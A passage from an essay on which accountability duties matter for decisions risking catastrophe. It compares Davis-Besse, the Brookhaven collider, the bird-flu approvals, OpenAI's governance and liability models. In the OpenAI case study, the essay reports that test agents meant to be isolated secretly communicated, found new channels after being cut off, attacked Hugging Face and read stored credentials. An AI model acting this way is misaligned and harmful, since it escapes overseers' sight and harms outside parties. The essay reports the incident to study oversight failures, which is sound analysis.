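FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002. On 7 March, during repairs, it found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through the cracked nozzles and eaten through the full 6 inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

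The NRC's staff had estimated the danger in November in four steps:

1. They put the chance that a nozzle would fail and release cooling water at about 1 in 50 a year.
2. They put the chance that such a leak would damage the core at about 1 in 370, a figure FirstEnergy had supplied.
3. Multiplying the two gave an extra risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year.
4. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year, which gave about 1 in 143,000. They rounded this to 1 in 200,000.

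The staff's estimate for the first step was about eight times FirstEnergy's, so they were not simply repeating the company's numbers. But the result was still high by the agency's own standards. For a permanent change to a plant, the NRC's guidance generally ruled out an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 a year or more, and the staff's figure was about five times that. For a temporary relaxation of a plant's operating rules, the suggested limit was 1 in 2 million, and the staff's figure was about ten times that. The NRC (2004) told GAO it was wrong to conclude that the estimate exceeded accepted levels. Officials argued that the exposure was brief and that the agency had sometimes allowed much higher risks elsewhere, but they had not written down that argument when they made the decision.

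A more serious problem was that the calculation covered only one way for the lid to fail. Three engineering professors who advised GAO found that NRC staff had left out corrosion because they assumed that the hot water would flash into steam and leave a harmless dry powder. French operators had found such corrosion in the previous decade, and an American industry institute had published tests in 1998 showing that boric acid could attack steel quickly at the lid's temperature. An NRC official said staff had not considered those tests because the institute had never formally submitted them to the agency, which charges a fee for submissions. In 2000 an engineer at the plant also showed the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the lid, but the inspector didn't know what they meant and did not pass it on.

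The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the extra chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown much higher, at 6 in 1,000. When the NRC (2004) released a preliminary version, it counted only four events since 1979 with higher estimates, including the Three Mile Island accident. It withheld the detailed analysis for fear of helping terrorists.

The two estimates are not directly comparable because the later one covers a whole year and includes faults in the emergency pumps and in the sump that feeds them, which staff had not known about in 2001. For the lid alone, the NRC put the risk at more than 1 in 10,000 for the year, at least about twice the staff's original annual figure. The reactor's safety margin is uncertain. It had been running at 2,185 pounds per square inch, and in laboratory tests on a copy of the damaged lid, one lining burst at 2,000 and another at 2,700.

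Meserve thought it unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about, and pointed out that the inspection found nozzle cracks within the range they had predicted. This is a good defence of their judgement about cracks but a weaker one of the procedure, because the staff had estimated only one danger and treated the result as the whole risk of running the plant. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC declined.

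### Brookhaven's review of its own collider

In July 1999 London's *Sunday Times* reported fears that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, then nearly finished, would smash gold nuclei together. One worry was that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The US Department of Energy owns Brookhaven, but a contractor runs it. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger. They concluded that the machine was safe, and the laboratory published their review that autumn, before the first collisions in June 2000.

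The four based their argument partly on theory and partly on the Moon's survival through billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays. Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, argued that if collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, some would fall into stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few explosions for this to happen often. The three physicists calculated that the chance of a disaster at Brookhaven was less than 1 in 50 million, and considered this reassuring.

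Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, disagreed in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, which he posted online in September 2000 and published in 2004. He multiplied the limit by the number of people then alive:

6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Expected deaths are the average number of deaths if the same gamble were taken many times. A safety authority would be unlikely to approve an experiment if it were assured only that the experiment would kill no more than 120 bystanders on average. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review was weaker still, allowing up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent compared these limits with government policies on radiation. He calculated that a consistent policy would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,000 trillion a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

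Kent's figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The physicists had theoretical reasons to believe the real risk was far lower, and the collider ran for about 25 years without incident. Kent objected to the claim that the astronomical evidence was enough by itself, which the Brookhaven panel made at first and later dropped. He also wanted people to settle what level of risk was acceptable before anyone built such a machine.

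A further difficulty is that a very small probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about colliders in 2010. The total risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in 50 million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million, five times the risk the argument gives. These numbers are only illustrative, but Davis-Besse shows that this added risk can be real. The NRC's calculation was roughly right for a nozzle failure but omitted the corrosion that nearly caused an accident.

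Brookhaven did badly on independence. Marburger chose the panel, all four members were physicists, and one of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment planned for the machine. There was no public comment period. Walter Wagner, who later sued over the Large Hadron Collider, asked federal courts to stop Brookhaven's machine, without success. But the panel had published its reasoning, so Kent could check it without anyone's permission.

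### Bird-flu experiments approved in private

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely spreads between people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had modified bird-flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Supporters hoped the work would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, while critics feared a modified virus could escape and start a pandemic.

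The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 while it reconsidered its policy. Over the next three years a federal advisory board met in public, the National Academies held two symposia, and a consultancy published a long study of the risks and benefits. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel of federal officials would review each proposal. The panel had to consider, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

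Outsiders therefore had a say in the general policy but not in the panel's first decisions. In February 2019 Jocelyn Kaiser reported in *Science* that the panel had approved projects by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The department had not announced the approvals, and it refused to release the panel's reviews, saying they contained confidential information about the grants. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins, objected in the *Washington Post* that nobody outside could see how officials had weighed the danger. The panel may have had excellent reasons, but outsiders could not test them against even the first of the *State Farm* questions.

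Most of this secrecy was lawful. The APA exempts grant decisions from notice and comment, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover committees made up entirely of federal officials. FOIA applies, but agencies may be able to refuse requests under its exemptions for business information and internal deliberation. Someone who lived near Kawaoka's laboratory would have struggled to show a court that an escape was imminent. Federal conflict rules bound the panel's members personally, but they did not address the department's funding of the research it was reviewing.

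Some of the conditions became public because Kawaoka shared them with Kaiser. One required him to alert his funder immediately if he produced a highly dangerous strain that spread through the air between ferrets. Such conditions depend on the laboratory reporting promptly. In December 2019 a trainee's air hose came loose in Kawaoka's laboratory during work with a modified bird-flu virus, and *USA Today* reported in 2023 that the university took about two months to tell the National Institutes of Health. Nobody fell ill, and the university maintained that the trainee had not been exposed. Also in 2023, GAO criticised the framework for not making clear which proposals funding agencies should send to the panel, which could review only the experiments that agencies referred.

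### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The bird-flu panel at least had to give its approval before the work began. No outside body had to approve the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain has compiled a timeline, largely from what OpenAI released after the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began exchanging messages; a team noticed that month but did not grasp what it meant | Nothing public |
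| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to a security test and advised that stopping it was unnecessary | Nothing public |
| 4 July | The agents crashed an internal server; rebuilding it happened to erase their message board | Nothing public |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and the agents found another way to communicate | Nothing public |
| A weekend in July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement |
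| About a week after the attack | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible | Hugging Face's account |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | OpenAI's account |

Only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion did OpenAI recognise it as the work of its own models. OpenAI might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it. Meanwhile, the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys.

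Staff had at least three opportunities to stop, in May, on 27 June and after the crash on 4 July. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. This is easier to see in hindsight, as Meserve argued about the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Like the inspector who saw the rust, the team that saw the message board in May had evidence of a serious problem without realising it. By July, though, OpenAI had connected the suspicious activity to a particular test, and it resumed testing anyway.

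What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew before the attack is still not public. The documents that would show whether managers had to inform the committee are not public either. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but this oversight comes after the harm, and the useful time to question the tests was between 27 June and 7 July.

The public may learn much less about OpenAI's decision than it did about the NRC's. An inspector general who did not report to the NRC staff under review interviewed them and, 13 months after their private votes, published the results. GAO then brought in its own engineers. California's attorney general can demand OpenAI's records but does not have to publish them, and no one has to produce a public account of the committee's part. The courts could not have helped beforehand, because Hugging Face had no way of knowing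 it was in danger. Now it has a concrete injury and knows who caused it, so it has a better chance in court than anyone had in the other three cases.

### The answers side by side

| Question | Davis-Besse, 2001 | Brookhaven, 1999 | Bird-flu approvals, reported 2019 | OpenAI's tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the deciders write down their reasons? | For the order they dropped, yes; for the delay, a year late | Yes, and published them before the first collisions | Any written reasons stayed private | Some advice is known; the full reasons are not public |
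| Whom did they hear? | The plant's owner | Four physicists | Officials and applicants; the public only on the general policy | No outsiders, as far as is known |
| Could outsiders see the records? | Mostly afterwards | Yes, for the main arguments | Hardly at all | Only after the attack, and in part |
| Who stood to gain? | The owner | The laboratory and at least one reviewer | The researchers, and the department that funded them | OpenAI |
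| Could a court act? | Probably not | Wagner tried and failed | Probably not | Not beforehand; Hugging Face could sue afterwards |
| What exposed the weakness, and when? | The inspection, before an accident; two official inquiries explained it later | A newspaper, before the first collisions; Kent, three months after them | A journalist, after the approvals | The victim, after the attack |

The four cases chosen here cannot show how often any duty works. They are well known because something went wrong or somebody objected, while a routine inspection that prevents an accident seldom gets a report. Rules on conflicts of interest or court review may also have stopped bad decisions without leaving a record.

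No lawsuit or conflict rule exposed the problem in any of these cases. Brookhaven published its reasons, which let an outsider, Kent, find a flaw in the case for safety without any harm having occurred, but the criticism came too late to affect the start of the experiments. Kaiser's reporting revealed the bird-flu approvals but not the reasoning behind them. The official inquiries into Davis-Besse were the most thorough, but they began only after an inspection, which is not one of the five duties, had found the hole in the lid.

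Earlier publication might have helped at Davis-Besse. The industry's corrosion tests had been available since 1998, and French operators knew the problem firsthand. If the NRC had published its four-step calculation in November 2001, an engineer who knew of either could have asked why it left out corrosion. Nobody can say whether one would have asked, but the reactor ran for another 11 weeks with the hole in its lid.

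## Which duties matter most when the harm could be catastrophic

Kent found the weak point in Brookhaven's case for safety three months after the collider had started. In most areas of government a criticism that comes three months late is still useful, because an agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped or repeal a bad rule. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, so some duties that serve ordinary government well are worth much less here. Five tests pick out the ones that would still help:

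1. The duty works before the act, while somebody can still stop it.
2. It keeps pace with the decision. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first warning about Astra to announcing the safeguards for release.
3. It survives justified secrecy, so it still works when the key evidence would help an attacker.
4. It protects people who hold no shares and have no contract with the company.
5. It does not depend on the goodwill of the people it restrains.

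The table applies the tests to the duties as US law imposes them on federal agencies.

| Duty | Before the act? | Fast enough? | Survives secrecy? | Protects outsiders? | Works without goodwill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Only just: reasons usually come with the decision | Yes | In summary form | Yes, if they can act on the reasons | Yes, where a court will hear the case |
| Hearing outsiders | Yes | For general rules only | Poorly | Yes, though businesses comment most | Mostly; agencies can claim exceptions |
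| Opening records | Rarely | No | Poorly | Yes, anyone can ask | Mostly; requesters can sue |
| Barring conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; prosecutors can act, but superiors can grant waivers |
| Answering to courts | Only if a judge grants a stay | Rarely | Partly; a judge can read papers in private | Only people with standing | Yes |

Rules on conflicts of interest work best, but they cannot catch honest mistakes. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who left corrosion out of the Davis-Besse calculation had no known stake in the plant.

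### Why damages come too late

An alternative to all five duties is to let companies decide as they like and make them pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared this approach with regulating beforehand. He argued that the choice should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and cost often favour lawsuits, because a company usually knows its product better than officials do and courts have no work until somebody gets hurt.

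A company's limited ability to pay weakens its incentive to prevent very large harms. At its closing price on 20 November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Suppose that a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, and value each life at $5 million, as Johnson did in his article on the collider. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1.5 billion because it cannot lose more than it has. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would therefore be worth its cost to the public but not to the company's stockholders. If the release could kill 100 million people, the expected harm would rise to $500 billion, while the company's expected loss would still be at most $1.5 billion.

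Economists call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (2005) concludes that such parties engage in harmful activities too often and take too little care. A legislature could require a company to hold enough assets or insurance before it takes the risk, which works for lorries and oil tankers. But no insurer could cover 100 million deaths, which at $5 million each would cost several times what the world produces in a year.

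The chance of never being sued also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. Victims of a cyberattack may not be able to show which model the attacker used, and a bad enough disaster would leave no claimants and no courts. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) ask whether insolvency and victims' reluctance to sue weaken prevention in the same way. In this example they do not, because a company that expects half its victims to sue still saves money by making the disaster smaller, while a company that would go bankrupt either way saves nothing by cutting the toll from 100 million to 10 million. The second company therefore has no financial reason to buy the safeguards that limit the worst cases.

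Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, and he thought existing law broadly did so. Frontier AI in the United States is an exception. But his point about knowledge still counts against a simple licensing scheme. An outside reviewer who knows much less than the company will make poor decisions, so whoever constrains the company before any harm occurs needs access to the company's information.

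### A simple model

The value of a duty depends on three chances:

value = P(the decision is wrong) × P(the duty exposes the error in time) × P(exposure stops the act)

A decision is "wrong" here if a competent person with all the evidence would have refused it, whether or not a disaster follows. Because the three chances are multiplied together, a duty is worthless if any one of them is zero.

American courts already ask a similar question. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, describes the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits. To decide how much procedure a person is due, judges weigh the interest at stake, the risk of error under the current procedure together with the probable value of an extra safeguard, and the burden on the government. The model divides "probable value" into parts.

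Suppose that a company plans to release a model in two weeks, and that one such decision in ten is wrong, or 1,000 out of 10,000. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

| Arrangement | Exposes the error in time | Exposure stops the release | Wrong releases stopped, per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider requests the records | 1% | 20% | 2 |
| An endangered person sues | 5% | 10% | 5 |
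| The company writes full reasons, but nobody who reads them can stop the release | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| A reviewer can halt the release but sees no reasons or test results | 5% | 80% | 40 |
| The same reviewer sees the reasons and the test results | 40% | 80% | 320 |
| The same, but the reviewer stands to gain from the release | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| The same, with a disinterested reviewer whose veto the company can ignore | 40% | 40% | 160 |

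Reasons alone stop nothing and a reviewer without them stops 40, but a reviewer who has them stops 320. The main difficulty with ranking the duties is that the value of each depends on which others are already in place.

The model also helps locate past failures. The responders at OpenAI had traced suspicious activity to a particular test by 27 June, but they advised that stopping it was unnecessary, so exposure led to nothing. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had the power to close the plant, but exposure failed because nobody in the room asked about corrosion.

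Conflict of interest rules need separate treatment because they mostly affect the chance that the decision is wrong. If barring people with a stake cut that chance from 10% to 8%, it would prevent 200 of the original 1,000 wrong releases without exposing anything. The well-informed reviewer would then stop 256 of the remaining 800, and 544 would still go ahead.

### Changing the numbers

Some of the slow duties become more useful when there is more time. If the company had to wait six months instead of two weeks, a records request might expose 30% of errors, which would stop 60 wrong releases instead of 2. Public comment would stop none on a two-week schedule, because the comment period alone lasts longer than that. For a general safety threshold that a company must set a year or more ahead, comment might expose 30% of errors and lead to a correction half the time, so 150 errors would be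 corrected.

The rate of wrong decisions does not change the order of the rows, because it multiplies them all equally, but it does affect whether a duty does more good than harm. Suppose that the well-informed reviewer also halts 5% of the 9,000 releases that were fine. The reviewer then makes 450 needless halts and 320 useful ones. For an ordinary product, this would probably do more harm than good. For a dangerous model, it does more good than harm as long as a wrong release does, on average, more than about 1.4 times the harm of a needless halt. People who think that a delay mainly helps a less careful rival would put the harm of a needless halt much higher.

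The model overestimates how many errors reviewers catch when they rely on the same evidence. Two independent reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64%, but two who rely on the same company tests might catch the same 40%. A second reviewer from the same profession, reading the same file, may add very little. This is a reason to hear from people like Kent, who start from different assumptions.

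### The case for putting reasons first

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, considers the duty to give reasons the most fundamental. He argues that unelected officials hold wide powers, that their claim to those powers rests mainly on special knowledge, and that their explanation is the only evidence they used it. He thinks courts and scholars get the order wrong when they treat reasons as a means to something else, as they usually do, because reasons help a person decide whether to appeal and help a judge decide the appeal. Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, likewise draws on deliberative democracy, the theory that citizens and officials should settle public questions by exchanging reasons, for an alternative way to make official power legitimate.

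Practical arguments also support a duty to give reasons. A hearing is a charade if the decision need not respond to anything people said there. Giving reasons also takes little work. Mashaw quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's reply to officials who complained about the burden: "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." A right to reasons could also extend to people whom the courts turn away. US law nearly always lets a regulated company challenge an agency, but it seldom lets the people whom the regulation protects do so. Because the right to reasons usually depends on having a hearing or a lawsuit, those people tend to lose that right as well. Mashaw would make the right independent of both, relying partly on ombudsmen, auditors and codes of conduct where judges cannot enforce it. EU law already does this in part by requiring reasons even for general measures that many people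 cannot challenge in court.

The practical benefits of giving public reasons have less support from evidence than from theory. Stiglitz's *Bureaucratic Reasoning* reports that sceptics have long doubted that public reasons do much, and that researchers have seldom tested the question. Laboratory experiments suggest that having to justify a decision helps mainly when people know beforehand that they will answer to a well-informed audience, so public reasons need readers who can act on them.

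### The case for putting courts first

The best support for the view that courts make the other duties effective comes from the history of one phrase in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Since 1946 the act has required agencies to publish a "concise general statement" of the basis and purpose of each rule. This requirement had little effect for about 20 years. In 1968 the federal appeals court in Washington warned against reading the phrase too literally and told agencies that it expected to see which major issues had come up and why the agency had reacted as it did. Judges began sending rules back to agencies that had not explained their decisions, even though Congress had not changed the wording of the requirement.

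In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to run a highway through a park in Memphis. No statute required the Secretary of Transportation to write down his reasons for choosing the route, and he had not done so. The Court refused to rely on explanations prepared for the lawsuit, and said that the trial judge could call the officials to testify instead. Mashaw observes that officials who want to avoid days of testimony will write down their reasons when they make the decision.

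So courts can influence thousands of decisions that nobody ever challenges, an advantage the table above leaves out. But this influence depends on a credible threat of a suit, which companies that dislike a regulator's caution can make and people endangered by an AI model rarely can. A body that expects lawsuits only from the companies it restrains may learn to explain its refusals more carefully than its approvals.

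### The case for putting interests first

In 1975 Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, listed eleven elements of a fair hearing and put an unbiased tribunal first, above notice, witnesses, lawyers and a written statement of reasons. Every other element depends on the person in charge being willing to change their mind. *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State* (2018) argues that a truly neutral decider is essential to accuracy as well as fairness, and that the risk of a wrong result rises sharply when the decider starts out preferring one side.

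Conflict-of-interest rules also don't depend on a leak, a lawsuit or a diligent reader, so they work just as well when test results are classified. The model gives some support for such rules, since a stake in the release cut the reviewer's value from 320 to 20. But a ban on owning shares doesn't stop reviewers from sharing a mistaken assumption, admiring the engineers whose work they are reviewing, or fearing for their jobs.

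### The case for a competent reviewer over any procedure

Some people would replace most procedure with one expert who has the power to say no. A 2017 review on the law blog Balkinization praises a book by Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, for showing that judges have good reasons to defer to agencies. The review argues that this deference has moved power inside agencies from lawyers to scientists, engineers and economists, who are better qualified to judge policy in their own fields. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous AI model. Few judges or members of the public could tell whether a safeguard against cyberattacks works, but a good security engineer with the test results might find out in a day. The engineer would also need a veto, because procedures only produce documents and cannot stop a release.

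The NRC's handling of Davis-Besse shows the limits of expert review. The agency had competent engineers, legal power and a drafted shutdown order, but it let the plant keep running once its staff began asking whether they expected an accident. Expert review works much better when a company needs approval to proceed than when the reviewer has to justify stopping it.

### Does legal review survive an emergency?

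Vermeule argued in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that legal control of agencies inevitably weakens in a crisis. He drew on the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist and Nazi supporter, who held that laws cannot specify in advance what an emergency will require. Vermeule found two kinds of gap in American law. In "black holes", the law exempts the government altogether, as the APA does for some military functions. In "grey holes", it imposes a flexible standard such as "arbitrary" or "good cause", and judges relax the standard until review is, in his words, "more apparent than real".

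Vermeule gave a plausible explanation for why judges defer to officials in emergencies. Judges believe that officials have better information, and that the difference grows in an emergency. They also know that they could be wrong, and fear that delay will lead to deaths. Posner and Vermeule (2009), in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, reject the "Madisonian view" that the executive should act only after public debate and authorisation by Congress, or take only interim measures until Congress meets. They think that legislators and judges in a crisis have little choice but to hand over power. Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, points out that Vermeule accepts the resulting gaps in the rule of law as unavoidable and regards efforts to close them as hopeless.

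The evidence is mixed on how far courts defer to the government in emergencies. Cass Sunstein found that federal appeals courts upheld the government in about 85% of the cases he studied from the seven years after the attacks of September 2001. But in *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration*, LeClercq (2022) found that lower courts blocked federal pandemic measures in nearly 63% of 51 decisions between September 2020 and July 2021. She argues that agencies were often carrying out the President's wishes instead of using their expertise, which removed the main reason for courts to defer to them. Judges were especially sceptical of agencies that claimed good cause to skip public comment.

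Epstein (2021), in *Administrative Law Consequentialism*, tested Vermeule's claim on 296 disputes over classified records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Courts sided with the government in 70.7% of cases before the 2001 attacks and 74.1% afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Epstein reads this as evidence against Vermeule, because the emergency changed so little. The results are still discouraging for anyone hoping to use the courts to see secret safety records, since judges sided with the government in about seven of ten cases even before the attacks.

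The pandemic cases are also a weak guide to an AI crisis. Many concerned visas, business loans and evictions, which judges understand well. A dispute about a dangerous model would look more like a national security case, where courts still defer strongly to the government. The Cato Institute describes a recent case in which a trial judge ruled that President Trump had no legal grounds for a domestic deployment of troops. An appeals court overruled the judge, holding that the President's assessment of the facts deserved a high degree of deference.

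Courts can also review government decisions in a limited way. During the Second World War, Congress set up the Emergency Court of Appeals to hear challenges to price controls. According to Legal History Blog's *Baylin Duryea on Judicial Review of Wartime Price Control* (2025), the court protected individual rights only as far as it could without damaging the scheme as a whole. A specialised court could learn the subject and act quickly. But this one protected people whom the government was regulating, and its approach would not have helped someone who thought the government was doing too little.

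Vermeule's argument also applies less directly to a company releasing a new model than to a government responding to an emergency. A judge who delays an emergency vaccine may cause deaths, but delaying a model usually costs its maker some revenue. But if officials say the country needs the model quickly, to defend its networks or keep ahead of a rival state, a court would probably defer to them, so it would be unwise to rely on judges to weigh the danger then.

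### What people at risk are owed

All of these arguments are about preventing harm, but there is a separate argument that people exposed to a grave risk deserve a justification even if it changes nothing. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, called contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. The justification has to work for each person individually. To justify a risk to a hospital manager in Nairobi, a company needs a reason that she could accept from her own position, with her patients at risk and no share in the profits. Telling her that the total benefits are large is not enough.

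Scanlon's test depends on whether such a reason exists, and does not obviously require anyone to tell the manager what it is. Mashaw's work supports telling her. He argues that people subjected to power without being given reasons become objects of someone else's plans, when they should be able to assess those plans for themselves. He was writing about governments, and a company that releases a model does not give anyone orders. But the manager cannot opt out of the danger, so her position is quite similar to that of someone under an official's authority.

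Giving reasons to people who have no vote has an old precedent. Kochan (2026) recounts that immediately after the Continental Congress approved the Declaration of Independence in 1776, it ordered copies for the state assemblies and military commanders and had the text read aloud. Those who heard it could not reverse the decision, and many would have to fight for it in a war already under way.

Contractualism is a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, but each person's risk is one in a million, which most people accept in ordinary travel. Scanlon does not allow small complaints to add up to a large one, so it may seem that nobody has a strong objection. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the risk beforehand or by the death that would follow.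 Either way, contractualism is more useful for deciding who deserves an explanation than for setting the limit on risk, where expected deaths are a better guide.

### A reasoned order

Removing one part at a time from the best arrangement in the model shows roughly how much each part matters in a single release decision. With every part in place, the reviewer stops 320 wrong releases.

| Part removed | Wrong releases still stopped | Loss |
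|---|---|---|
| Power to halt the release | 0 | 320 |
| The reviewer's independence | 20 | 300 |
| Reasons and records | 40 | 280 |
| Means of enforcing the veto | 160 | 160 |

The difference between 300 and 280 means nothing, since the inputs are made up. But the five tests give some grounds for the same order:

1. **A competent reviewer whose approval the company needs before it acts.** None of the five duties quite supplies this. Courts come closest, and they are usually too slow.
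2. **Rules on interests**, for the reviewer as well as the managers. They are quick and survive secrecy, and without them the company's reasons go to a friendly reader.
3. **Written reasons, with the records behind them**, which the reviewer should get before the decision. The public should get a summary. That summary may score close to zero in the model, but the moral argument requires it anyway.
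4. **Court enforcement.** A judge who cannot assess a model can still answer a simple question, such as whether the reviewer approved it. Courts are much better at that than at weighing a small chance of disaster.
5. **Public comment and records requests**, which come too late for most releases.

This order puts Mashaw's preferred duty third, though he could fairly reply that the reviewer is useless without it. The order relies on courts only for questions they might still answer in an emergency.

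This ranking could reverse under different assumptions, most importantly about how much time is available. When a company sets a general threshold months ahead, the duty to hear outsiders moves up to second or third, because there is time for their comments to have an effect and they need little secret information to contribute. Courts and records requests also matter much more for a reactor, which takes years to license and build.

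The order of these duties also depends on what causes most bad decisions. If the main causes are ignorance and shared assumptions, as at Davis-Besse, duties to give reasons, keep records and hear outside critics should come before rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules should stay ahead only if most bad decisions come from money and ambition. Nobody has measured which causes are more common at AI companies.

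The case for the reviewer fails if no reviewer can be both competent and secure in the job. Few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies or hope to. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can probably dismiss a public reviewer who says no. If the reviewer is likely to be weak, public reasons and court review should rank first, because they give many people the power to object.

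Which duties matter most also depends on whether a company can withdraw the model after release. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it the same day, so a journalist's discovery or a court order may still prevent most of the harm a month after release. Once the company has published the weights, anyone can copy them and no later duty can help. The order above best fits models with published weights and any other case in which a single use of the model could do the damage.

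## How to give a private board the missing duties

In *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003), Jody Freeman, a law professor now at Harvard, argued that when a government pays private firms to run prisons or nursing homes, it can use the deal to extend the public's legal protections. In return for the work, it can require a firm to take on public duties such as explaining its decisions, opening its records or holding hearings. Freeman called this "publicization". She was answering scholars who worried that the public loses its legal protections under such deals.

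Her approach works only if the government controls something the firm wants. AI companies don't need a licence to release a model, but OpenAI did need two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring, and they made it accept conditions. Anthropic never needed anything like that from a state, and no state has obtained similar promises from it.

Someone designing a mission board has four main options:

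| Option | Duties it supplies | Who enforces it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an attorney general | Information for the state, a yearly public report, some rules on conflicts, a court for disputes | The attorney general | Both sides agree to end it, or the attorney general stops enforcing it |
| State law | Published safety frameworks, incident reports to the state | Usually the attorney general | The state repeals it, or Congress overrides it |
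| Public approval of a private body's rules | All five, at least in part | A federal regulator and the courts | Congress repeals it, or a court finds it unconstitutional |
| Voluntary procedure | Whatever the company chooses, usually reasons and some hearing of outsiders | Mostly the company itself | The company stops paying or changes its rules |

### OpenAI's agreement, a year on

OpenAI made nearly identical promises to California and Delaware in October 2025. The table gives the main terms on accountability.

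| Promise | What outsiders know a year later |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the company's charter, but nobody outside can see how directors apply it |
| The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits only on the Foundation's board, and receives all safety information that goes to the company's board | Zico Kolter remains chair |
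| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | OpenAI met this in September 2026 with Paul Christiano |
| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of certain corporate changes | No such change is known |
| Senior staff are available to meet the attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year | Nothing about the meetings is public |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | OpenAI appears to have missed the first deadline |

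Outsiders cannot check most of California's agreement with OpenAI. In September, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of its terms and could confirm that OpenAI was meeting five. It presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise, and it doubted or could not yet judge the other seven. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of those seven.

The notice terms have a serious gap because they don't require OpenAI to tell California about a dangerous test result, an escape from a test environment or a planned release. OpenAI has to warn the state before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a cut in the Foundation's special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also give notice before it materially changes the SSC's authority. The attorney general can hire experts at the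 Foundation's expense, but only to review the changes that need 21 days' notice.

The mission-only rule also has a weakness, because a director could sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly benefits humanity. OpenAI's mission statement no longer mentions safety, although the Delaware Department of Justice said in 2025 that the mission includes "the safe development and distribution of such technology". OpenAI and the attorneys general could avoid a dispute over this by writing that phrase into the company's charter.

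Conflicts of interest are another weak point. The agreement requires "robust" conflict policies, but OpenAI has not published them. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the agreement OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The deal may have been lawful if disinterested directors approved it knowing the facts, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

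### How the agreement could weaken

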